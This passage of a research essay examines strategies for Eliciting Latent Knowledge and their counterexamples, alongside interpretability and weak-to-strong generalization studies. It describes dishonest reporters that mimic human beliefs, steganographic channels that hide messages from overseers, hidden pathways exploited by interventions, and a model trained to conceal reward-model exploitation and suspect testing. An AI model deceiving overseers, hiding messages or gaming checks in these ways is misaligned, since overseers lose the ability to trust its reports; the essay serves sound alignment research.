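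The breaker replies that it may be possible to predict what people will believe before it is possible to predict what will happen. A reporter penalized for every further variable it uses does best to start at the beginning of the predictor's computation and stop once the improvement in its answer no longer justifies the added penalty. If the predictor is enormous, the reporter can stop much earlier by searching at each step for an argument that already settles the question, perhaps using a rougher and faster simulation of the remaining computation. An honest reporter would accept only arguments about where the diamond will be. A dishonest one could also accept arguments about what people will believe, and answer as soon as it found either kind. The two kinds agree wherever the training labels are correct, so the dishonest reporter loses no accuracy there and can sometimes stop earlier.

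In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. As an invented example, suppose the predictor processes events in order and uses one unit of computation per second of video. The robber tampers with the camera at 10 seconds and decides at 60 seconds whether to take the diamond, and the video ends at 120 seconds. In one training scene the robber gives up and leaves, so people correctly label the diamond as safe at 60 seconds. To give this answer, the plain human simulator needs 120 units, the direct translator needs 60, and the dishonest reporter needs about 10 plus the computation for its search, so training favors the dishonest reporter. It gives the same answer when the robber takes the diamond.

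This reporter would still reveal the theft if a robber stole the diamond first and covered it up afterwards, because the theft would be certain before people's beliefs were. That helps little when an AI is searching for plans that get a good answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that the vault's own actions might carry out the kind of tampering that this reporter misses, because no other kind would get it to answer that the diamond is safe.

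### Limiting how many values the reporter reads

Some contestants in 2022 proposed penalising the reporter for the number of internal values, or activations, that it reads. Others added a *reconstructor*, a second model that reads the same activations as the reporter and predicts the video from them. The reporter is penalised if that prediction succeeds. The Alignment Research Center's account of the contest gives a separate counterexample for each way of choosing the activations.

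If the reporter can choose different activations in each scene, the limit also fails when the robber tampers first. The activations that represent the tampering may be enough to show what people will believe, while the truth about the diamond depends on many more. The reconstructor doesn't prevent this, because the activations that reveal people's beliefs may also reveal less of the video than those that reveal the truth.

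Developers could instead choose in advance a small set of activations for the reporter to read for each question. This might work for the predictor in the Game of Life, where the cells at a given place and time always occupy the same part of the latent state. But another predictor might keep a list of sentences in some internal language and add each fact as it comes up. The position of the sentence about the diamond would then depend on which facts the predictor had added before it. Fixed positions would often contain nothing about the diamond, so the reporter has to be able to read others, which brings back the first counterexample.

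The third option is to train many reporters and hide a random selection of activations from each. Some of them might then see enough to translate but too little to simulate people. ARC's counterexample is a predictor from which simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose translation needs *N* particular activations, simulation needs *k* others, and developers hide each activation with probability *ε*. The chance that a reporter can translate but not simulate is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*N*</sup>[1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>]. If *k* is much smaller than *N*, the best choice of *ε* is about 1/*N*, which gives

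$$\max_{\varepsilon}\;(1-\varepsilon)^N\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\big]\approx\frac{k}{2.718\,N}.$$

With *k* = 10 and *N* = 1,000, about one reporter in 270 can translate but not simulate. With *N* = 1,000,000, about one in 270,000 can. The odds are worse if simulation can use any of several sets of activations. Hiding activations in cleverer patterns might improve the odds, but ARC thinks the same counterexamples apply. Other contestants proposed having a second model compress the latent state before the reporter reads it, so that this model determines what is discarded.

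### Requiring continuity

Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, noticed that the human simulator can change its answer abruptly when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a robber hides a theft from the camera by raising a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes 1 second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each later attempt. Suppose also that the tenth attempt, at about 2 milliseconds, is the first to fit between two camera frames. People can see the screen going up in the first nine attempts but not in the tenth, so the human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts.

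Marks proposes penalising reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult. The most direct way is to compare the predictor's latent states. Developers would find pairs of scenes in which the predictor's activations are close together, and ask the reporter about things that should vary smoothly, such as an object's position.

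The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is again a predictor that stores sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the latent state but reverses the meaning. For example, the predictor might store "The thief did not swap the diamond for a fake" in one scene and the same sentence without "not" in another. The direct translator must change its answer completely between the two scenes. If the fake looks perfect, the human simulator gives the same answer both times, so it is penalised less.

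Developers might try to make the predictor use a smoother representation, such as one in which nearby states always lead to nearby videos. ARC doesn't know whether such a representation exists in general. Small differences in the world can also have large effects, as when a ball with slightly less momentum fails to get over the top of a slope and is somewhere very different a few seconds later. ARC has not found a definition of continuity that avoids these problems, or one under which the direct translator is reliably more continuous than the human simulator.

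Christiano had earlier looked for a more general condition than closeness. Let *t* be a change that people can describe in words, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. Let *f′* apply this change to the AI's histories of the world and *f* apply it to human ones. The correct map *c* from the AI's histories to human ones should then satisfy

$$c\big(f'(t,s')\big)=f\big(t,c(s')\big),$$

so that changing a history and then translating it gives the same result as translating it first and then changing it. The trouble is that developers have to learn *f′*, which describes the change in the AI's unfamiliar terms. Christiano saw no way to do this without using *c\**, the detour through the footage that defines the human simulator.

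### Changing an answer and rerunning the predictor

Abram Demski, another prizewinner, proposed using the reporter to carry out experiments on the predictor. The Alignment Research Center describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. A person questions the reporter about a scene and chooses an answer to change, for instance by asking what would have followed if the diamond had been gone at noon.
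2. The developers search for the smallest change to the latent state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
3. They recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed values.
4. The reporter answers more questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

With the direct translator, the change in step 2 should remove the diamond from the predictor's model of the room at noon. After step 3, the later video shows an empty pedestal, and the answers are consistent. With the human simulator, altering the predicted picture at noon may be enough to change the answer. But the predictor may compute later pictures from its model of the room, which still contains the diamond. In that case the diamond reappears a moment later, which a person would find implausible.

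The right change is easiest to make if the reporter is *local*, meaning that each of its answers depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. A local reporter isn't always possible, as with the predictor that stores facts in no fixed order. If the reporter isn't local, step 2 needs another definition of the right change, and ARC doubts that any definition works.

A dishonest reporter can exploit the definition that requires the change to affect as few activations as possible. It reads one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates people as usual. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "the diamond was gone at noon", and gives the answers a person would give about that situation after seeing the video. Writing a short message into the signal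 changes far fewer activations than removing a diamond from a detailed model of the room and adjusting everything the diamond affects, so the search in step 2 finds the message. The answers then pass every plausibility check, because they come from a simulation of what a person would consider plausible.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Researchers who study trained networks have run into a closely related problem. *Causal abstraction* is a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general definition. Let *L* be the network and *H* the procedure. One map, *τ*, translates states of the network into values of the procedure's variables, and another, *ω*, translates changes to the network into changes to the procedure. The two maps have to satisfy

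$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i))=\text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every change *i* that the test allows. In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result has to match making the corresponding change to the procedure and running that. In Demski's scheme the reporter plays the part of *τ*, and people's ideas about what would follow from a change play the part of *H*.

A common test task presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A network could solve this by checking each pair separately and then comparing the results. To find out whether it does, researchers run it on one input and replace the part of its state that supposedly records whether the second pair matches with the same part from a run on another input. They then check whether the output is what the procedure would give after the same swap. The proportion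 of swaps that pass this check is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers need a map to isolate it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the network's state that isolates the variable. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find the procedure in a network trained on the pairs task.

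In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider maps more flexible than a rotation. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any procedure that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the same task, under a few assumptions they consider reasonable for current models. The main ones are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the procedure's variables. Since each layer still identifies the input, a complex enough map can compute whatever variable the procedure calls for and then choose a state that produces the required output. The map then does the computation that researchers were looking for in the network.

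Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. On the pairs task, a rotation worked less well in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are harder to use there, but the difference disappeared with a flexible map. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. With flexible maps, models with random weights matched a simple procedure perfectly, and two trained models too small to learn the task matched it less accurately. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a large enough map had near-perfect accuracy from the start. A linear map's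 accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely.

In practice, these maps have limits. One procedure for the pairs task copies the first object and works out the answer from there. For this procedure, flexible maps stayed at about 50%. The maps also failed on new names when the researchers trained and tested on different sets of names.

The result is a problem for Demski's scheme, because a reporter flexible enough to translate an alien predictor may also be flexible enough to pass the tests without translating. Restricting reporters to linear maps would exclude many that pass this way. But in the worst case in the Game of Life, the direct translator is long and complicated, so the restriction would exclude it too. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

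Geiger and colleagues reply that the theorem describes a legitimate, minimal sense in which a network implements a procedure. Someone with even a contrived map can control the network in the procedure's terms. But they deny that every such map explains how the network works. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and they expect this to require representations that are "native to how the system works". The failure on new names supports them by showing that tests on new inputs can expose a contrived map.

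This standard is less useful for ELK, because the human simulator also passes on every new scene where developers can check its answers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a map can pass tests of exact agreement under interventions without showing where the network represents each variable. So even perfect agreement would not tell a developer whether the reporter had read the predictor's representation of the diamond or of the picture.

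### Hidden pathways

The signal counterexample also has a parallel in experiments that alter a network's internal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods for altering the state produce states the network never reaches on ordinary inputs. Such a state can activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is otherwise inactive but affects the output when active.

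Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has three units and classifies an input as A if their total is positive, and otherwise as B. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a class B input changes the network's answer to A, as expected. But for one of the two class B inputs, the change comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive for every ordinary input, so the result reveals nothing about how the network normally recognises A. They reduce the problem with a penalty that draws altered states towards ordinary ones, but warn that smaller deviations can still activate hidden pathways.

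Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily a search finds such pathways. They planted them in four language models (124 million to 7 billion parameters) and made sure none was active on any test prompt. They then used distributed alignment search to find changes that made a model switch its answer. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about someone such as a king with "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successful changes worked mainly through the planted pathway. The fourth kind was spread over many neurons, each kept within its normal range, and accounted for 6–25% of them. In a task on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, GPT-2 mostly used its own mechanism. The search seems to use a hidden pathway when that is easier than the normal route, much as the search for the smallest change would choose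 the signal.

Rejecting changes that lead to unusual states may miss these cases. On the "he" or "she" task, successful changes that depended on a planted pathway were usually closer to the model's ordinary states than those that did not. Checking later layers worked better. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in those layers reduced the share of successes that came mainly through a planted pathway from nearly all to under 5%. Barring the search from the directions that carried the genuine information helped little. The search then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes on this task still came through the first three kinds of pathway.

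The researchers had built these pathways themselves, so the results don't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful changes from standard methods depended on unusual activity in later layers. In an unmodified Qwen model, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task depended on such activity when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions. Liu and Chen call these candidates because they can't rule out that the model uses the same mechanism naturally. Their test also misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range. It caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which a planted pathway of that kind had produced the answer.

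A dishonest reporter would have an advantage that these networks lacked, because in ELK the reporter is still learning while developers test it. Liu and Chen kept the models fixed during the search, but training the reporter could create a signal where there was none.

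## Rewarding answers that help another AI

Developers could also judge a reporter by whether a second AI can use its answers. The direct translator's answers summarise what the predictor has worked out, so they should help with any task that depends on that knowledge. In the 2022 contest, 16 individuals or teams won prizes for versions of this idea, more than for any other.

In the most common version, a second AI, the *auxiliary model*, reads the reporter's answers and guesses the predictor's activations. Other contestants wanted it to predict later observations or to act in the physical world, especially by tampering with sensors or defending them. It might get only a few answers, or it might question the reporter freely until it had a nearly complete picture of the scene in human terms. When the task is to guess the activations, training could minimise

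$$\text{error on the labelled questions}+\mu\,\min_{A}\;\mathbb E\,\big\lVert z-A(\text{the reporter's answers about }z)\big\rVert^2,$$

where *z* is the latent state, *A* is the auxiliary model and *μ* sets the weight of the second term.

The auxiliary model should have limited computing power. With unlimited power, it could work out which latent states would have led the random-seed reporter to its arbitrary story, and enough such stories would identify *z*. A limited model can't undo a thorough scrambling, so those stories wouldn't help it. But it can easily use the statement that the diamond is gone, which narrows down the activations that represent the pedestal.

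### Messages hidden in the answers

The reporter can avoid this obstacle by using a code that is easy to read. The Alignment Research Center's first counterexample is *steganography*, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. If ten words in an answer each have an equally good synonym, the choice among the 1,024 possible wordings carries ten bits, whatever the answer says about the diamond. The reporter and the auxiliary model are trained together, so they can learn a convention that people don't notice.

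The reporter can also use questions that people can't answer as a channel to the other AI. Developers have no labels for these questions, so training doesn't penalise invented answers. Suppose there are 100 such yes–no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. The true answers then carry at most 47 bits, while a reporter that ignores the truth can send 100 bits. ARC believes that channels like these essentially always exist, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that fail because of them.

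The prizewinners tried to close both channels. Developers can strip out the wording or let the reporter choose only from a short list of answers. They can also require the answers to be consistent, so that the reporter can't invent each one separately. If it reports that a thief left through the window, its answers about the glass and the alarm have to match. To send a message, the reporter must then find a whole story that encodes the message and that people would consider plausible, which could take far more computation.

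In ARC's harder counterexample, such stories take little computation to find because many facts can't be determined from the video. The simplest case is a question about the far side of the moon, since no consistency check connects the answer to the vault. Developers can leave out irrelevant questions, but they need to ask about tampering. Once people consider tampering possible, they can't tell from the video who did it, how they did it or what has happened behind the false picture.

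Suppose people can think of 128 equally plausible ways to fake the footage, but the AI nearly always uses the same one. An honest description of the method is almost useless to the auxiliary model, which could have guessed it. A reporter that freely chooses which of the 128 to name can send the auxiliary model seven bits of information. It can also choose whether to say that tampering occurred based on the message it is sending.

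Encoding messages this way may be intractable in general, so ARC regarded the counterexample as a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat. The reward may also favor information unrelated to the diamond. Guessing activations well depends on whatever makes them vary most, which in a detailed model of the vault might be the lighting. A reporter with some freedom in its answers would then get more reward by encoding the lighting than by describing a theft.

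### Compressing the latent state

In a related proposal, a *compressor* turns the latent state into a short code *Z* before the reporter sees it. *Z* must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions *S*. Developers either make *Z* as small as possible or penalise the compressor if another AI can reconstruct the video from *Z*. They hope that discarding the video will hurt the human simulator more than the direct translator, because the human simulator works from the video.

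ARC's counterexample moves the simulation into the compressor, which still has access to everything. The compressor predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and how probable that person would find each possible set of answers to *S*. It then assigns shorter codes to more probable sets. In an ideal code, a set with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so one that the person considers 50% likely takes one bit. The reporter only has to decode *Z*, and its answers contain all the person's mistakes.

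This code beats any that would leave the translation to the reporter, because it can discard everything in the latent state that means nothing to people. However, it may be impossible to compute, since the obvious method has to list every possible world. ARC also concedes that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. The counterexample works only if some approximation to the ideal code takes little compute and works better than translating, which is a further pessimistic assumption. ARC expects that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate people in others.

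### Borrowing human reasoning

The predictor itself could benefit from an honest reporter if it could delegate some of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms. The predictor would run for a while, and the reporter would translate its state into the human Bayes net. The second AI would do inference in that net, perhaps much better than a person could, and the reporter would translate the result back for the predictor to use. This could save the predictor some computation if the reporter translates honestly, but not if it simulates a human, because simulating a person's conclusions requires doing the person's inference first.

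But the reporter can also get useful work out of the second AI by describing a fictitious scene. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long computation *C*. The reporter describes a vault with a computer that is running *C* and will open the door if the result is even. To work out what happens next, the second AI has to run *C*. If the second AI spends nearly all its effort on *C*, the predictor is using it almost as well as possible, even though the scene has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

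A less contrived reporter might describe what imaginary extra cameras would show. In ordinary scenes, these descriptions would help the second AI reason about the vault and lead to correct answers on the labelled questions. But they would mislead people whenever the tampering would have fooled those cameras too.

Rewarding answers that help a person predict the rest of the video is even worse. Suppose the diamond is gone and a photograph of it covers the lens. A person told that the diamond is safe will correctly predict a picture of a diamond, while one told only that it is gone may predict an empty pedestal. The human simulator has access to the predicted video and reports the beliefs that fit it best, so a person who reasons from those beliefs will usually predict well.

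Producing answers that match the future video takes the simulator more computation. A builder could try to penalise the extra computation, but the dishonest reporter from the previous section can stop as soon as the predictor has calculated that the tampering will succeed, before it calculates what will happen to the diamond.

### Turning activations into text

Some recent activation verbalization methods train on objectives much like those in the contest. The closest match is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at the AI company Anthropic. It starts from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* reads an activation *h* and writes an explanation *e* of up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The *reconstructor* sees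 only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert h-\text{Reconstructor}(e)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The verbalizer replaces the reporter and the reconstructor replaces the auxiliary model, but nobody asks questions or labels the answers. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. After this step, the reconstructions typically account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to 60–80%.

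In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a prediction task instead. They split a passage of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. An encoder reads a Llama model's activations on the middle part and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts for each token. A decoder, an adapted copy of the same model, receives these concepts and predicts the last part. This resembles the contest entries in which the auxiliary model predicts future observations. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about the model, such as what it assumes about a user. On gender and age, two user attributes held out from that training, the decoder eventually matched a similar system that read the activations directly.

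*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model, called an activation oracle, trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The training set has about a million examples, including questions about instructions the other model had received and yes–no questions about texts, such as whether a statement is true. The oracle also learns to predict the words before or after the passage that the activations came from. Training never tests whether another AI can use the oracle's answers, so the method has less in common with the contest idea. Its use of questions with known answers makes it closer to ARC's baseline strategy.

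### Encoded and invented content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something like ARC's first counterexample in early experiments. When they left out the initial training on summaries, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even though reconstruction improved. The summaries and a penalty that limits how far further training can move the verbalizer have so far kept the text readable. The researchers think enough optimisation would probably still lead to a hidden code.

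To look for such a code, they paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow over training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences made reconstruction much worse, but that also removes real information. These results are good evidence against messages encoded in the wording, but they provide little evidence about ARC's harder counterexample, because a message encoded in the choice of claims would survive translation into French.

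The explanations contain false claims. One explanation of a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Both patterns are too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

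A false but related claim probably helps by pointing the reconstructor to the right topic, which requires no secret code. But training still rewards the false claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training while reconstruction improved, so making the explanations more useful to the reconstructor did not make them more accurate in detail.

Concept decoders are easier to inspect because every answer depends on a short list of concepts. When the Llama model refused a harmful request, it typically cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability. Huang and colleagues checked the list and found that concepts associated with liability were active. The concepts' labels can be misleading, though. In one example, the model assumed that the user was male, and the labels of the relevant concepts described the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could infer the user's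 gender from these concepts, but a person reading the labels might think the conversation was about somebody called Jeff.

Another difficulty is that a system may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that alone. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training models on facts about 100 fictional people, then showing a model only a person's name and asking the oracle about details the name doesn't reveal, such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles extract some knowledge absent from the text, but not reliably.

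*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that oracles are still hard to evaluate because they can recover the input text. It also finds problems with the conversational training data and with the task of predicting nearby words. Its remedies include better conversations and activations from several layers, but it predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task that needs no labels.

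### Models that keep secrets

Models trained to conceal something provide a more direct test, because researchers know what the model is hiding. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On another model, which followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence.

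An oracle may also build a plausible answer out of the question it is asked, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to an explanation that mentions a fact unprompted. When they turned some of their verbalizers into oracles, they found that simple rewording could shift the scores by ten percentage points.

They tested their autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included a fabricated study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting errors in the scoring. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, reports that auditors with an autoencoder won 12–15% of the time without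 access to the training data. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals.

The autoencoder was trained only on generic text, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights already contained information about the fabricated study. The verbalizer might therefore have produced the secret partly from its own weights instead of from the activation. This possibility makes the result weaker evidence of faithful translation, though it would matter little to an auditor who can confirm the finding another way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

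One way to check an explanation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the autoencoder's explanation indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line on "mouse" or "house" instead. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because it connects the text to something the model uses.

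It is harder to check whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, because nobody can observe its actual belief. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, explanations showed such suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never expressed it. The researchers checked whether the measure responded sensibly to changes in the test. When they made the prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations. They conclude that the method can detect unspoken suspicion, but its percentages do not measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

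Describing a single activation takes hundreds of tokens, which also limits how widely developers can use autoencoders. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that tools for inspecting activations are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey considers it urgent to improve and evaluate these tools as well as deploy them.

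## Training reporters on successively stronger predictors

A complexity penalty fails when translating an alien predictor takes more bits than describing how people reason. Three winning entries in ARC's contest, by Derek Shiller, by Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and by Oam Patel, try to avoid that comparison. Developers train a series of predictors *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>, …, *M*<sub>N</sub>, each a little more capable than the last, and a reporter *R*<sub>k</sub> for each predictor *M*<sub>k</sub>. They penalise the first reporter for its complexity, and every later reporter only for how much it differs from the one before it.

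In its account of the contest, the Alignment Research Center explains why this might work. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions, so *R*<sub>1</sub> has a good chance of being honest. Replacing a translator with a human simulator always adds at least a fixed amount of complexity. Adapting the translator to the next predictor should add less if the two predictors are similar enough.

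Suppose a human simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe, regardless of the predictor, while the direct translator takes 2,000 bits for *M*<sub>1</sub> and another 3,000 for each later predictor.

| Predictor | Whole direct translator, bits | Honest update, bits | Switch to human simulator, bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *M*<sub>1</sub> | 2,000 | – | – |
| *M*<sub>2</sub> | 5,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
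| *M*<sub>4</sub> | 11,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| *M*<sub>10</sub> | 29,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

A penalty on total complexity would favour the simulator from *M*<sub>4</sub> onwards. With a penalty on changes, the honest update incurs a smaller penalty at every step, and *M*<sub>10</sub> has a direct translator almost three times as long as the simulator.

The steps have to be small. If the developers went straight from *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>5</sub>, the honest update would take 12,000 bits, more than switching to a human simulator. They also have to fix each reporter before training the next, because optimizing all ten together would favor simulation. A human simulator uses only the predicted video, so it hardly needs updating, and simulating people from the start takes about 10,000 bits over the whole series, compared with 29,000 for honesty. If the predictors already contain a model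 of people that a reporter can read, as in Christiano's two-head scheme, switching to simulation may take fewer bits than the honest update.

ARC notes that the strategy is close to a common hope among machine learning researchers. These researchers expect a system trained to be honest early on to stay honest, because preserving honesty takes only small updates, while abandoning it would take a larger one.

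Developers could also train a map from each predictor's activations to those of the next weaker predictor, so that only *M*<sub>1</sub> would need a reporter that answers people. The bad solution at each step would be to simulate the weaker predictor, which is nearly as complex as the stronger one, so simulation would save less. But the training targets would be the weaker predictor's activations, which would reflect its mistakes. If a map matched them perfectly, people would get the weaker predictor's beliefs and lose whatever only the stronger one had inferred.

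### When the predictor changes its method

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that improves by adopting a way of predicting unrelated to its old one, which ARC calls a new *mode*. In the Game of Life, an early predictor might track moving patterns such as gliders, roughly as people do, while a later one might track every cell. There may be no obvious intermediate.

The predictor can still change gradually. It could average a forecast from each mode, giving the cell mode a weight of 1% at first and more later. The direct translator can't change as gradually, because covering the cell mode at all requires a whole new translation. As in the earlier example, that translation can take hundreds of times as many bits as describing people's rules, and neither length depends on how much weight the predictor gives the cells. The reporter may lose little at first by ignoring the cell mode, but once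 the mode matters enough to cover, simulating people adds fewer bits than translating from cells.

The reporter then becomes a mixture. It translates what the predictor represents as patterns, but gives the answer a person would give about anything the predictor represents only as cells. If only the cell mode detects the soup in the adversary's wall, for instance, the reporter says that the wall is intact. The reporter was honest about *M*<sub>1</sub>, and every update since then has been the easiest available, but it translates less and less as the predictor relies more on the cell mode.

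A builder can reply that useful intermediate modes might exist even if they aren't obvious. A predictor could simulate the important regions cell by cell and model the rest as patterns, using an internal translator to turn a glider into cells when it enters an important region. This predictor might forecast better than an average of two separate modes, and the reporter could adapt to it more gradually.

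ARC answers that the strategy is needed only where direct translation is more complex than either mode of prediction. It finds it easy to assume that in such a world the predictor would do better at prediction if it used its capacity to improve the new mode until it replaces the old one, rather than to build an internal translator. ARC gives no evidence that real networks develop this way. A builder who wanted to rule this out would have to show that gradual routes between modes always exist and that training would take them.

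### Passing labels up a chain of models

The experiments closest to ARC's strategy have one model label the training data for a stronger one. ARC's strategy instead trains every reporter on human labels and uses the previous reporter only as the starting point. The experiments therefore test whether the stronger model can do better than the flawed model that labelled its data, and they don't penalise changes between reporters.

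Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set the pattern at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{score of the larger model trained on correct labels}-\text{teacher's score}} .$$

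A student that learns only to imitate its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

On 22 sets of language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of it. Results on chess puzzles fell in between. Students did well with a teacher close to their own size but recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest ones.

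Because of the chess results, the researchers tried several small steps, inserting two models of intermediate size that each learned from the model below and labelled data for the model above. This *bootstrapping* raised the PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Smaller steps could help less in those settings because a larger gap between teacher and student had not lowered the PGR.

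Burns and colleagues cited the human simulator as a reason to expect students to copy their teachers' mistakes, and they found some copying. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student was most accurate would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying and, for the smallest teacher and largest student, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

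Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which seems encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiments than in the problem those experiments are meant to model. There is little reason for a large language model to represent the mistakes of a small one, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. Their models were also trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. No such text exists for what a superhuman model discovers by itself.

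Two papers also tried an intermediate model. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), adding one consistently lowered a measure of how much the strong model, Mistral-7B, deceived its weaker supervisor, but did not eliminate the deception. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) placed GPT-3.5 Turbo between a weak model and GPT-4o mini. The extra step gave some protection, but the weak labels still reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy too much.

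Later work looked more closely at when weak labels fail. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical model, a student trained on biased weak labels does not converge on the right answers. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often did worse than their teachers when the kind of data changed. Their method learns how much weight to give each of several weak teachers, and it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on such data. This helps only if some of the teachers are reliable on the new data, but every earlier reporter may be unreliable when a predictor adopts a new mode.

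### Choosing which labels to pass on

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, obtained larger gains from a chain by discarding doubtful labels at each step. Their trust function is a small network that reads the teacher's activations and estimates the probability that its answer is right. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. The chain began with a model of 0.6 billion parameters that solved 6.9% of chess puzzles, and ended with one of 14 billion, which scored as follows:

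| Labels for the 14-billion-parameter model | One step from the smallest model | Chain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Filtered by trust function | 44.1% | 48.2% |

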